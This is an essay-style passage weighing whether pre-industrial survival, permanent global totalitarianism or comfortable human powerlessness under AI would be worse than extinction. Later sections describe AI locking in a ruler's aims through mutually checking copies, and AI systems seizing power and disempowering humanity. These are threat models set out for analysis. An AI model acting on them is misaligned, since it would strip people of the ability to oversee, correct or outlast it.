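The best available evidence about pre-industrial life comes from people who already live mostly from the land. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,966 interviews at 19 sites in 18 countries. People rated their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.8. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala. Four sites averaged above 8, similar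 to the richest countries. Estimated cash income at most sites was less than $1,000 per person per year.

These scores are high compared with the Gallup World Poll, in which no country with an income below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5. Part of the gap arises because the surveys ask different questions. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible life, and the simpler satisfaction question has recently produced answers about one point higher in the same countries.

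Wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Adding the village where people lived raised the figure to 35%. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that social support and trust may matter more than money. If so, survivors living in communities without industry might still fare well.

Other studies are mostly encouraging too. *Happy without money* found high well-being on three measures in communities in two countries that barely used money. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier reports of high satisfaction among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people. But *Happy just because* (Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues, 2021) found only moderate satisfaction among 474 adults from the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo. On a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", the average was slightly above "fair". People mostly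 gave reasons when they were dissatisfied, and the most common reasons concerned health, which would presumably be worse in a world without modern medicine.

### What their answers can't show

These surveys are good evidence that people can be content with little money, but weaker evidence about life in a world without industry. Galbraith and colleagues measured wealth partly by counting motorbikes, refrigerators and mobile phones, and 64% of the households had received some cash during the study period.

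The answers also don't locate the welfare zero point, since nobody has shown that it falls at 5, the middle of the scale. Baum and colleagues propose a more direct test, which counts an experience as negative if the person would rather be unconscious, other things equal. They expect most people's experiences to be positive by this test even in bleak conditions, since people adapt, and they cite a study that found a reasonable quality of life among sex workers in the slums of Calcutta. But we can't tell from a satisfaction score whether people who adapt come to feel better or come to expect less and grade their lives more kindly.

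The interviewers spoke only to household heads, so the answers leave out everyone who died young. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, combined data from 20 hunter-gatherer and 43 historical populations. They estimated that about 27% of infants died in their first year and 47.5% of children died before puberty. At those rates, for the population to stay the same size, women who reached adulthood would need to have nearly four children each, on average, and would lose almost two of them.

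These deaths are terrible, but they may not be enough to make the total negative. Suppose that 525 of every 1,000 children grow up and live to 50, with a net welfare of 1 per year, and that the other 475 die at an average age of two, with a net welfare of −5 per year. The survivors contribute 26,250 and the others −4,750, so the short lives would have to be more than five times as bad to cancel out the survivors' welfare. The parents' grief should already be reflected in the survivors' answers.

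Violence is another reason for caution. *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers* reports figures showing that homicide and war killed about 1 in 100 people per year among the Hiwi of Venezuela before contact with outsiders, compared with 1 in 2,500 among the Hadza of Tanzania. At those rates, the chance of a violent death over forty years is one in three for the Hiwi and less than 2% for the Hadza. One suggested explanation is that colonial governments suppressed fighting in Africa, although killings within groups were also rarer there. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* suggests that the Hiwi may be the better guide to the distant past. People living after a collapse would have no outside government to keep the peace.

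A large population would probably live under governments, which might not be kind. Baum and colleagues note that grain is easy to store and transport, so rulers can easily tax it, which helps states form. Many of the 500 million farmers in the table would be peasants in such states. Satisfaction in a fishing village with some independence is weak evidence about the life of a serf. So the evidence that these lives would be worth living is reasonably good for small communities but thin for the large farming populations that would make the total substantial.

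### What would put it below extinction

On the total view, any positive average ranks this outcome above extinction, but on other views happiness must exceed suffering by a larger margin. With the invented 5 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, the ranking reverses if the critical level is above 1 or if suffering counts more than 1.25 times as much as happiness. If the survey answers justified 7 and 2 instead, the ranking would reverse only with a critical level above 5 or a weight on suffering above 3.5. Child mortality also matters more on a critical-level view, which counts short lives against an outcome even if they contain little suffering.

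Counting the welfare of wild animals can reverse the ranking even on the total view. Pre-industrial people would hunt and clear land, and their effect on wildlife would grow with their numbers, so a larger population wouldn't make survival more likely to be better than extinction. If each unit of human life displaced more than one unit of net animal welfare, survival would be worse than extinction at any population size. A rich civilization with a net welfare of 8 per unit could do much more of this harm and still be better than extinction. Bostrom suggests that it might also help wild animals one day, which pre-industrial people could hardly do.

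The suffering of farmed animals is a reason to rank a pre-industrial world higher. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and Baum and colleagues think it plausible that factory farming causes so much suffering that today's world has negative total value. Pre-industrial farmers would keep animals, but not on that scale. Someone who accepts Baum and colleagues' judgement could prefer permanent pre-industrial survival to civilization continuing as it is.

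### The value of a surviving remnant

All these comparisons assume that nobody will ever rebuild, but the survivors could not know that. Their survival would have option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Bostrom argues that we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and that this is a strong reason to preserve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Foragers would retain very little of that ability, but their descendants might regain it.

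If there is a chance p that they eventually recover, the expected value of their survival is

p × 7,920 + (1 − p) × 10

Once p, the chance of recovery, exceeds about 0.13%, the possible recovery contributes more value than the pre-industrial lives. It can also make survival better than extinction on views that rank permanent stagnation below extinction. This takes a 0.17% chance with a critical level of 2, and about 1.2% with a weight of 3 on suffering.

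Baum and colleagues tentatively put the odds far higher. They think farming would probably return if people lost it, and that industry is about as likely to return as not. If industry did return, it would most likely be in the early generations, while people still had some of our knowledge, though survivors might blame industry for the disaster and reject it. If industry hadn't returned after tens of thousands of years, the option would be worth much less.

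Option value can also be negative. *Population After a Catastrophe* argues that a full recovery is unlikely, and that worlds that do recover will probably have values very different from ours. Suppose every recovery led either to flourishing or to astronomical suffering. On the total view, the chance of recovery would be worth having if slightly more than half of recoveries led to flourishing. If suffering counted three times as much, more than four in five would have to.

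Extinction can't be reversed, but survivors could in principle still choose it later. Bostrom thinks humanity should ideally acquire the means to end itself collectively and painlessly, in the unlikely case that long deliberation showed this to be best, but only once we were wise enough not to use them by mistake. Scattered farmers who had lost touch with each other could not deliberate as a species or carry out such a decision without first rebuilding much of civilization.

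## Would a permanent global totalitarian regime be worse than extinction?

Survivors of a collapse to pre-industrial conditions would keep some chance that their descendants might build something better. A permanent world dictatorship could keep far more people alive, with better technology, but deny their descendants that chance. In the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar and his co-authors wrote that a long future under a particularly brutal regime of this kind "could arguably be worse than complete extinction", but they didn't argue for the claim. Whether they were right depends mostly on how long such a regime could last and how bad its subjects' lives would be.

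### What makes a regime totalitarian

Totalitarian rulers control much more of people's lives than most dictators, who leave them some privacy. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) uses the historian Richard Pipes's list of the features of totalitarian regimes: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy.

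Caplan, an economist, traces all of these to the aim of turning ordinary, fairly selfish people into willing servants of the state. People don't want to change that much, so the rulers have to threaten them and often carry out the threats. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet regime killed about 20 million civilians, the Nazis 25 million, and Maoist China 65 million, including 30 million who starved in the Great Leap Forward.

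He thinks only a small fraction of this brutality was needed to keep power. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. A regime that had ruled for centuries might have stopped trying to remake its subjects long ago and want only to stay in charge. If so, the death tolls of the twentieth century are a poor guide to what it would be like.

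### Why past regimes ended

In *1984*, George Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form, or it loses confidence in itself. Nazi Germany fell to conquest. Caplan finds no serious opposition to Hitler inside the country and thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive.

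The Soviet and Chinese regimes changed from the top, after their most tyrannical leaders died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people than Stalin had and freed most of the slave labourers. Later leaders stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes", but as they aged it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated beyond his control. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death and dismantled much of Mao's system.

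Caplan argues that these systems were most secure when they worked worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so their failures alone don't explain their collapse. Reform came in better times, from leaders who were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to preserve the system. They had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can seal its borders, as North Korea did, but then it falls behind its neighbours and may become easy to conquer. A world regime would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate without the risk of conquest, and its officials would never see a better way to live.

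Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

| What he assumes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
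| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

He admits that these are guesses, and they rest on little historical evidence, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically a single case. But the last two rows differ by a factor of 250, so in his view nearly all of the danger comes from political unification.

### How AI could close the exits

Caplan expected the main technological threats to come from advances that solved the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose sceptics in the party, genetic engineering for obedience, or drugs that keep a dictator alive. AI could solve this problem and others.

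Dictators have always depended on other people. They need soldiers to shoot and officials to pass on orders, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed only one person or a small group, a mutiny or a general strike would achieve nothing. The same systems could help the group seize power, since a coup also needs people to carry it out. Power might instead concentrate gradually, as the owners of AI grew richer and everyone else found it harder to tell what was going on.

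AI could also make surveillance more useful to totalitarian regimes, because a system that read and listened to everything could watch the ruling elite as closely as it watched everyone else. Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make these regimes last longer, because the main threat to them came from hidden doubters near the top rather than from dissidents. That doubt was reasonable when surveillance required huge numbers of people. According to an article reposted by Annabaa (2020), one in every 100 East Germans was an informant.

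Of the ways a totalitarian regime can end, succession might be the one AI blocks most completely. A human successor has his own beliefs, whereas an exact copy of an AI system has the same aims as the original. To keep the regime going without a human successor, a ruler could train a system to pursue his aims, store copies in many places, and have them check one another so that any copy whose aims changed could be restored from the rest.

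This assumes that a ruler could give a powerful AI system his own aims and rely on it to keep them, which nobody yet knows how to do. If he failed, the AI system might rule in his place. Caplan also doubted Bostrom's suggestion that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the world. He thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its discoverer could exploit it. His objection is weaker if AI systems help to build better ones, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

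### How long is permanent?

Even a thousand-year regime would be very short on the scale of the invented numbers. If a unit of life is 10^15 years, eight billion people living for a thousand years make up less than a hundredth of a unit. At brutal totalitarianism's average welfare of −2, the regime would subtract about 0.016 from the total, and flourishing, worth 8,000, could still follow. On the total view, the regime would hardly matter, though dozens of generations would have lived and died in misery.

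The brutal regime in the table contains 100 units of life, which is enough for a billion people to live under it for 100 million years, or a million centuries. Suppose it had a one in a million chance of falling in each century. It would then have about a 63% chance of falling at some point. If flourishing followed whenever it fell, the expected value would be roughly

0.63 × 8,000 − 0.37 × 200 ≈ 5,000

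which is far better than extinction. For the brutal regime to rank below extinction, its chance of falling would have to be less than about one in 40 million per century. If the mediocre future followed instead of flourishing, the threshold would be about one in 3 million. These sums slightly favour survival, because a regime that fell late would leave less time for anything good to happen afterwards.

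No human government has come close to such stability, so a regime run by people would almost certainly end, though it might end in extinction. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Farquhar and his co-authors also expect global totalitarianism to make other existential risks worse. But even if extinction were always ten times as likely as liberation, the regime would have a 1 in 11 chance of ending in liberation. If flourishing followed, that chance would be worth about 727, which would outweigh the earlier misery unless a billion people had lived under the regime for over 360 million years.

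On the total view, the claim that such a regime would be worse than extinction depends on something like AI making it far more stable than any government so far. If AI did that, the regime could also be much larger than the one in the table. With 1,000 units of life, as many as in the flourishing future, brutal totalitarianism would be worth −2,000 and harsh totalitarianism +1,000. Greater size and duration move the total further from zero, but whether it is positive or negative depends on how people live.

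### Were lives under these regimes worth living?

Tucker Davey, a writer at the Future of Life Institute, is quoted in an article reposted by Annabaa as saying that a regime worse than extinction would leave people with "absolutely no freedom, no privacy, no hope of escaping". His description is more about people's lack of liberty than about how bad their lives would be. Someone with no privacy and no hope of escape might still enjoy her meals and love her children, while a prisoner under torture may be in a state worse than nonexistence even if the regime is about to fall.

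Direct evidence about welfare under totalitarian regimes is poor. People who feared the secret police had strong reason to tell interviewers that life was good. Refugees could speak freely, but they are the people most likely to have hated the regime. Interviews also leave out everyone who died. Even honest answers from a representative sample would not show where the welfare zero point lies, which was a problem with the surveys of small-scale societies too.

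Later opinion is no substitute for the testimony of people who lived under a regime. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites polls in which approval of Stalin's historical legacy in Russia rose from 28% in 2012 to 63% in 2023. Stalin died in 1953, so very few respondents in either year can have had adult memories of his rule, and the rise is better evidence about modern propaganda than about life in the 1930s.

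People's behavior provides a little more evidence. Communist regimes made it hard to travel abroad, presumably because many people would have left. Their wish to leave shows that life would have been better elsewhere, but not that it would have been better never to have lived.

North Korea is probably the closest existing example of life under such a regime. Nearly half of its 26 million people are malnourished, and the regime uses forced labour, torture and summary executions in its political prison camps. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concludes that the great majority of North Koreans live in misery. That is a reasonable inference from their conditions, but it isn't based on their own reports. Poverty alone would not show that they are miserable, since Galbraith and colleagues found high satisfaction in many communities with very little money. But they suggested that trust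 and social support might explain those results, and a state full of informers damages both.

Suppose most people under a regime have an average welfare of +1 per unit of life, the level of harsh totalitarianism, and its prisoners have −8, the level of astronomical suffering. The average for the whole population would fall to zero only if one person in nine were a prisoner, and to −2, the level of brutal totalitarianism, only if one in three were. A regime could more easily become worse than extinction by making ordinary life slightly bad for everyone, through hunger, exhaustion and fear, than by imprisoning that many people.

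A lasting regime would also have to kill people at a much lower rate than in the worst cases, or it would soon cause extinction. In Cambodia, about a quarter of the population died in three years under the Khmer Rouge. That is about 9% a year, far more than births could replace. At that rate, with no births, fewer than one person in 10,000 would be left after a century.

Most lives under a lasting regime would plausibly be worth living, but the case for this rests more on what regimes need to last than on testimony from their subjects. It also matters only on views that don't require a life to be very good before it adds value. With a critical level of 2, or with suffering counting three times as much as happiness, even harsh totalitarianism ranked below extinction.

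### Rulers who want power and rulers who want suffering

A ruler who only wants power has no reason to make people more miserable than obedience requires. Caplan suggests that psychiatric drugs or genetic engineering could make people so docile that a totalitarian regime would hardly need violence, as in *Brave New World*. Perfect surveillance might also reduce the need for violence, since a ruler who knows who is plotting against him has less reason to terrorise everyone else.

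AI could also make an indifferent ruler more dangerous. Stalin needed peasants and factory workers, but a ruler whose machines did all the work would lose nothing if his subjects starved. He would also have little reason to keep billions of unhappy people alive, so indifference seems more likely to lead to neglect and a shrinking population than to mass suffering.

A ruler who wants others to suffer would be much worse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes two kinds of people who often want this. Malevolent people have strong traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, and mostly act in their own interest. Ideological fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Many would die for their cause. Stalin, Mao and Hitler seem to have been both malevolent and fanatical.

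*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes about 153 million deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, with fanatical actors responsible for 138 million of them. The classifications involve many judgement calls, but the share would be high even with considerable error. The paper looks at what rulers want mainly because technology keeps reducing unintended harm, such as deaths from infection and hunger. As people gain more control over the world, its condition depends more on the aims of whoever is in charge. An ordinary ruler might use better technology to govern with less violence, while a sadistic one could use it to cause more pain.

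Caplan writes that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", and supports this with a speech from *1984* in which a party official promises a world of "progress towards more pain". His remark fits only a sadistic regime, one that wants pain for its own sake, as Orwell's official does. But most of Caplan's chapter is about leaders who used cruelty to change people's behaviour and whose successors cared mainly about keeping control.

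Such wishes may not be very rare. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked 1,084 people whether, if hell does not exist, humans should create one to torment the wicked forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed, answered "forever" when asked separately how long such people should be in unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19% and 25% gave all three answers. The survey averaged fewer than 200 people per country, and someone who gives a vengeful answer on a questionnaire might well be unwilling to act on it. But a ruler who held this view and had advanced AI would not need many people to agree with him.

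How bad that would be depends largely on how much weight we give to suffering. Suppose fanatics ran an otherwise flourishing world and kept 1% of its people at the level of astronomical suffering. On the symmetric view, the total would be 990 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 7,840, almost as good as flourishing. On this view, the world would be worse than extinction only if each victim's life were more than 99 times as bad as each other person's life was good. Many people would find it hard to call a world with 1% of its people suffering like this nearly ideal, and this seems a better reason to doubt the symmetric view than ordinary tyrannies give.

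Fanatics have handicaps that make them less likely to win control of the world. Their dogmatism slows science, as when the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and their intolerance makes it hard to find allies. The three states that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts as clearly under fanatical rule (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) produce about 0.5% of the world's output. These handicaps would matter much less once fanatics controlled the world and had no rivals.

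Cruel regimes would normally soften over time. Caplan observes that the founders of totalitarian movements are usually sincere, but that many later members join for the privileges, and leaders turn from remaking human nature to holding on to power. Successors don't inherit a founder's convictions, which is largely why Khrushchev and Deng were milder than the men they replaced and why their regimes eventually changed or fell. If human officials ran a world regime for long enough, it would probably become milder and eventually end.

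An AI system that faithfully preserved the founder's aims would keep the regime from softening or ending. The regimes most likely to be worse than extinction are therefore those in which a cruel ruler takes control when such systems already exist and uses them to lock in his aims before anyone less committed can succeed him.

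## What was at issue in the Cold War dispute over "better red than dead"?

During the Cold War, people in the West feared a world dictatorship under Soviet rule and weighed it against nuclear war. Some said "better red than dead" and others "better dead than red". They were often arguing about three questions at once: which outcome would be worse, which policies would make the worse one more likely, and who had the right to choose for everyone else.

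### The slogan and its reversal

The earliest use of "better red than dead" cited in Word Histories' *'better red than dead'* (2018) is from July 1958, when an Ohio newspaper applied it to the election campaign of West German socialists. The newspaper treated the vote as a test of the government's nuclear arms policy. People often credit the British philosopher Bertrand Russell with the phrase, but he attributed it to "West German friends of peace".

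The reversed version, "Better Dead than Red", is older. In 1930, *The Nation* suggested it as a sarcastic epitaph for workers who starved, in a comment on a factory owner who screened job applicants for "dangerous ideas". In September 1959, a woman used it in earnest at a Chicago rally against the Soviet leader Khrushchev's visit. It became popular across the United States during Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign, according to Poster House's entry for *I'd Rather Be Red Than Dead*, a poster from about 1969 that reversed the phrase again.

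### Was Soviet rule worse than extinction?

In 1958, Russell wrote that if the only remaining alternatives were Communist domination and human extinction, domination would be "the lesser of two evils". The American philosopher Sidney Hook disagreed in "A Foreign Policy for Survival", published in *The New Leader*. BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's archives, dates the article to the 7 April issue. In July, the magazine printed Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Both men returned to the argument over the next few years.

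According to *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Hook thought Russian domination of the world would be so terrible that it would be better for humanity to end. Russell replied that we don't know the future, and that if humanity survived, life might become far better than it had ever been. His example was the Mongol Empire, where the horrors of Genghis Khan's time and the admirable reign of Kublai Khan were only about a generation apart. He admitted that Hook could have cited examples pointing the other way, and that they both found it hard to argue logically.

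Russell (1961) argued more firmly in *Has Man a Future?* that even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies claimed, later generations could improve on it. People had in time reformed or swept away many dreadful tyrannies, but nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses".

Counterexamples weaken this argument only slightly, because it needs only a modest chance of improvement. On the invented numbers, a 1 in 41 chance of flourishing was enough to make brutal totalitarianism as good as extinction. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the required chance rises only to 1 in 6.

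A better reply is that past tyrannies had rivals. Hook (1962) noted that resistance to Hitler had depended on other countries that were still free or still hostile to him. A Communist world government would have no such enemies. It could also set up fake underground groups to trap its opponents, and if it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any region that sheltered a resistance movement. But Hook's argument is about revolt from below, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes changed from the top. His argument makes Russell's hope less likely to come true but doesn't rule it out, unless something like AI could make a regime permanent.

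In a 1958 book about the atom bomb, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that totalitarian rule was as great a threat as the bomb, which could destroy life, because total rule could destroy everything that makes life worth living. This argument supports ranking the two together only if total rule would be complete and lasting. Soviet rule in the 1950s was harsh, but people living under it still had families, friends and private pleasures.

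Hook also appealed to values other than survival. He argued that if fear of nuclear war justified surrendering to the Kremlin, the people who died fighting Hitler could ask why they had been expected to die resisting evils that others now found tolerable. To praise their war while urging surrender, he wrote, was "to mock the dead". Christianity Today also condemned preferring domination to nuclear war, calling it "an all-time low for moral expediency".

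These arguments show that some things are worth dying for, but they don't show that an empty world would be better than a Communist one. Most people who died fighting Hitler hoped that others would live in freedom afterwards. Russell similarly argued that the death of Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who demanded liberty or death, might have helped bring about liberty, whereas a nuclear war could not. Even Herman Kahn, a strategist who argued that countries could survive such a war, expected it to lead at best to what he called "disaster socialism".

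Hook anticipated this objection and replied that there was reason to doubt that a nuclear war would destroy the free world. He called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict the end of all life and civilization. He may have been right, but a war with many survivors is a different outcome from extinction. In his 1962 article, he was therefore defending a milder position than the preference for extinction that Russell attributed to him.

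The political philosopher Hannah Arendt accused both sides of bad faith. In *On Revolution* (1963), she wrote that people who say "better dead than red" privately expect the losses to be smaller than predicted, while people who say "better red than dead" privately expect that slavery won't be so bad and that freedom will return one day. The charge seems too harsh on Russell and Hook, who stated these expectations openly and gave reasons for them. But she was right that neither of them was mainly comparing permanent slavery with extinction.

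Russell's record suggests that the choice depended heavily on how destructive a war would be. In October 1945, worried by reports of Soviet conduct in eastern Europe, he wrote that he would prefer an atomic war, with all its chaos, to universal domination. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and it had very few. A war fought with them would have left most of humanity alive, so someone could have preferred war in 1945 and domination in 1958 without changing their values.

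### Which policy made the worse outcome more likely?

Two people can agree that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet rule and still disagree about whether to keep nuclear weapons. The philosopher Anthony Kenny describes both sides in *The Logic of Deterrence*. Some people say we should get rid of the weapons because no sane or moral war could involve them. Others say we must keep them because deterrence is the only safe way to prevent the war that everyone fears.

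Hook belonged to the second group. He called it "patently absurd" to think that the West could only fight a nuclear war or surrender, since it was then doing neither. He expected the Soviet leaders to start a war only if they were sure of an easy victory, so he thought the West could avoid both outcomes by staying strong. He warned that if the West disarmed alone, it might end up "both Red and Dead".

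His argument about resistance movements also suggests why announcing a preference is risky. If a government says it would rather surrender than suffer a nuclear attack, an enemy can make it surrender by threatening one. Someone could therefore believe it is better to be red than dead and still have good reason not to say so.

Russell thought deterrence was far more dangerous than Hook did. In February 1958, according to a news report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958), he gave humanity an even chance of lasting another forty years, which implies a risk of about 1.7% per year. In his 1961 book he emphasised accidents. American radar had mistaken flocks of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and bombers had taken off before anyone discovered the mistake. He argued that an accidental war was unlikely in any given month but almost certain over enough years. His proposals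 in early 1958 were also more limited than surrender. The New Republic's *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (1958) lists a summit meeting, an end to the production of nuclear weapons, which Britain should begin alone if necessary, and a neutral zone as part of a settlement in Germany.

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, made the premises of this kind of argument explicit. He pointed out that each policy changes the chances of both war and domination, so the choice is not simply between one and the other. He argued that nuclear war would be a far greater evil than Soviet domination. A policy that makes war less likely is therefore better even if it makes domination more likely, as long as the chance of domination doesn't rise by significantly more than the chance of war falls and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. He believed that the United States would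 meet these conditions if it gave up its nuclear weapons and defended itself by other means. He concluded only that this would be better than the deterrence policy of the time, and allowed that a very small nuclear arsenal might be better still.

McMahan admitted that his argument would probably fail if deterrence were fairly safe. Disarmament could then do little to reduce the risk of war, but it could still greatly increase the risk of domination. He gave several reasons to think deterrence was dangerous, including false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and the development of weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles, which tempted each side to strike first. These are good reasons to think the risk was real, but we can't infer from them how much of it disarmament would have removed.

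McMahan's argument also relies on future generations. He held that ensuring they exist is much more important than ensuring that, if they exist, they don't live under Soviet rule. The table uses the invented numbers to test this claim on the total view. In the table, avoiding both war and Soviet rule leads to flourishing, and Soviet rule, if it lasts, has the value of harsh totalitarianism. The last two columns show how many percentage points of extra risk of Soviet domination would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of war by one point.

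| Chance that Soviet rule gives way to flourishing | If war kills everyone | If war causes a collapse with a 90% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.2 |

If war would kill everyone and Soviet rule would never end, both outcomes lose nearly all the value of the future, so it is worth accepting only about one percentage point more risk of Soviet domination to reduce the risk of war by one point. If Soviet rule would probably end, as Russell expected, it is worth accepting a much larger increase. But if survivors of a war would probably rebuild and Soviet rule would be permanent, domination is the greater threat to future generations. McMahan's premise about future generations therefore holds only if war could well end humanity or Soviet rule probably would not last.

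In every row, the war would be much worse for people alive at the time, whose deaths barely affect these totals. McMahan argued for this separately. He thought that most people in the West would probably find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already under it did, and that a nuclear war would probably kill most people in the West.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka, by contrast, argued that nuclear deterrence was permissible. He saw it as accepting a smaller risk of the graver disaster, nuclear war, to avoid a greater risk of the lesser one, domination by the rival superpower. Nobody could calculate reliable expected values for this choice, but Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, held that a great deal can be at stake even when such calculations are impossible. In earlier work, he had rejected maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome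 is least bad, and defended a new principle that permitted deterrence.

One rule that could support deterrence is to minimise the chance that either disaster happens. Like Bostrom's maxipok, this rule treats very different failures as equally bad. That does little harm in the first row of the table if war kills everyone, because the two losses are almost equal, but it would be a serious mistake in the third row.

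In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) rejected this kind of weighing. He argued that we have no right to gamble with extinction, even if the odds are good, because nobody would get another chance if we lost. The same reasoning would forbid any gamble that risked permanent tyranny, since its subjects would not get another chance. When every available policy carries some risk of both, Schell's principle gives no basis for choosing among the policies.

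The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the superpowers never fought a nuclear war. The collapse is some evidence for Russell's belief that such regimes end, although the Soviet Union had freer and richer neighbours. The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence that deterrence was safe, because even Russell gave humanity about an even chance of surviving the period.

### Who may choose for everyone?

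Arendt distinguished risking your own life for your country's freedom from risking the existence of the human species. A person who would rather die than live under communism can choose that for herself, but a nuclear war would also impose her choice on people who disagree. Russell applied this to countries that had stayed out of the conflict. He argued that whatever right a nation has to defend its own form of government, it has no right to kill millions of people in India and Africa who "wish only to be let alone".

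McMahan used the value of liberty to argue against those who preferred war. People who found life under Soviet rule unbearable could still choose to die, he argued, but people killed in a nuclear war would have no choice. This is a strong point about those who would be killed, but it understates what surrender would impose. Most people who hate living under a dictatorship want to live in freedom rather than die, and surrender would take away the option of freedom without their consent.

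Some writers rejected the risk whatever its expected results. The American diplomat George Kennan held that a religious conscience must reject the possible destruction of the human race. One response to him, *Liberty or Death*, objected that this was the same absolute, either-or morality he criticised in other people's views of the Cold War. Douglas Lackey, in *Immoral Risks*, also criticised deterrence on deontological grounds, which concern duties rather than consequences. Someone taking this approach can condemn nuclear threats without deciding whether extinction would be worse than tyranny.

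An opinion poll that asked people to choose between fighting a nuclear war and living under communism would not show how they rank extinction. Arendt's remark explains part of the problem, since someone who chose war might expect most people to survive it. Others might choose war to sound resolute, hoping to deter an attack. McMahan's distinctions explain more, because respondents could be thinking about their own lives, their country, the whole world or future generations, and might answer differently for each.

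Differences between countries would be hard to interpret too. Russell cited an estimate that a war between the two alliances would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everybody in Britain and Western Europe. British respondents who believed this estimate would expect no chance of surviving, while Americans would expect some. They could give opposite answers even if they agreed about how bad human extinction would be.

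## Is comfortable but powerless survival under AI control a catastrophe?

Both sides in the Cold War dispute assumed that people would go on ruling the world, well or badly. Advanced AI could end human rule. Humanity would then be disempowered, meaning that it had permanently lost the ability to decide its own future, but the AI systems in charge might still keep people fed, healthy and entertained. On the invented numbers, average welfare under comfortable powerlessness is 7, almost as high as in the flourishing future, but its value is only 70 units, compared with 8,000 for flourishing.

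### A takeover that spares people

In the most discussed version of AI takeover, AI systems seize power suddenly. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) outlines the usual argument for expecting this. AI systems keep improving, partly because they help to build better ones, until they outperform people in many fields and perhaps outnumber them. Some of these systems pursue goals, and they try to acquire money, technology and political influence because these help with almost any goal. They succeed because people have already given them control of much of the economy and the armed forces. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that their goals include human well-being. Bales thinks the argument is worth taking seriously but far from proven, and guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

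It isn't obvious what it would mean for humanity to lose power. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that disempowering us would help AI systems to achieve a wide range of goals. In a forum thread about *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he granted that he could have explained the notion more clearly. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment:

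- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't do.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or form relationships.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilization.

People living comfortably but without power under AI control would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. They would probably also be dominated, at least in the sense that the AI would have the power to control them. Bales argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

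Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, compares people in this situation to giant pandas. Humans keep pandas alive but decide how much forest they get. Similarly, a superintelligent AI might conserve our species while using nearly everything else to create a future with almost no value. Forethought counts this as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

People would probably lose more than pandas have, because pandas never had a civilization to direct. The first generation would know what had happened, though their great-grandchildren might find it normal.

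### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could end up equally powerless even if no AI system ever tried to seize control. They note that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers and human minds to function. We rarely notice this dependence because it has always existed.

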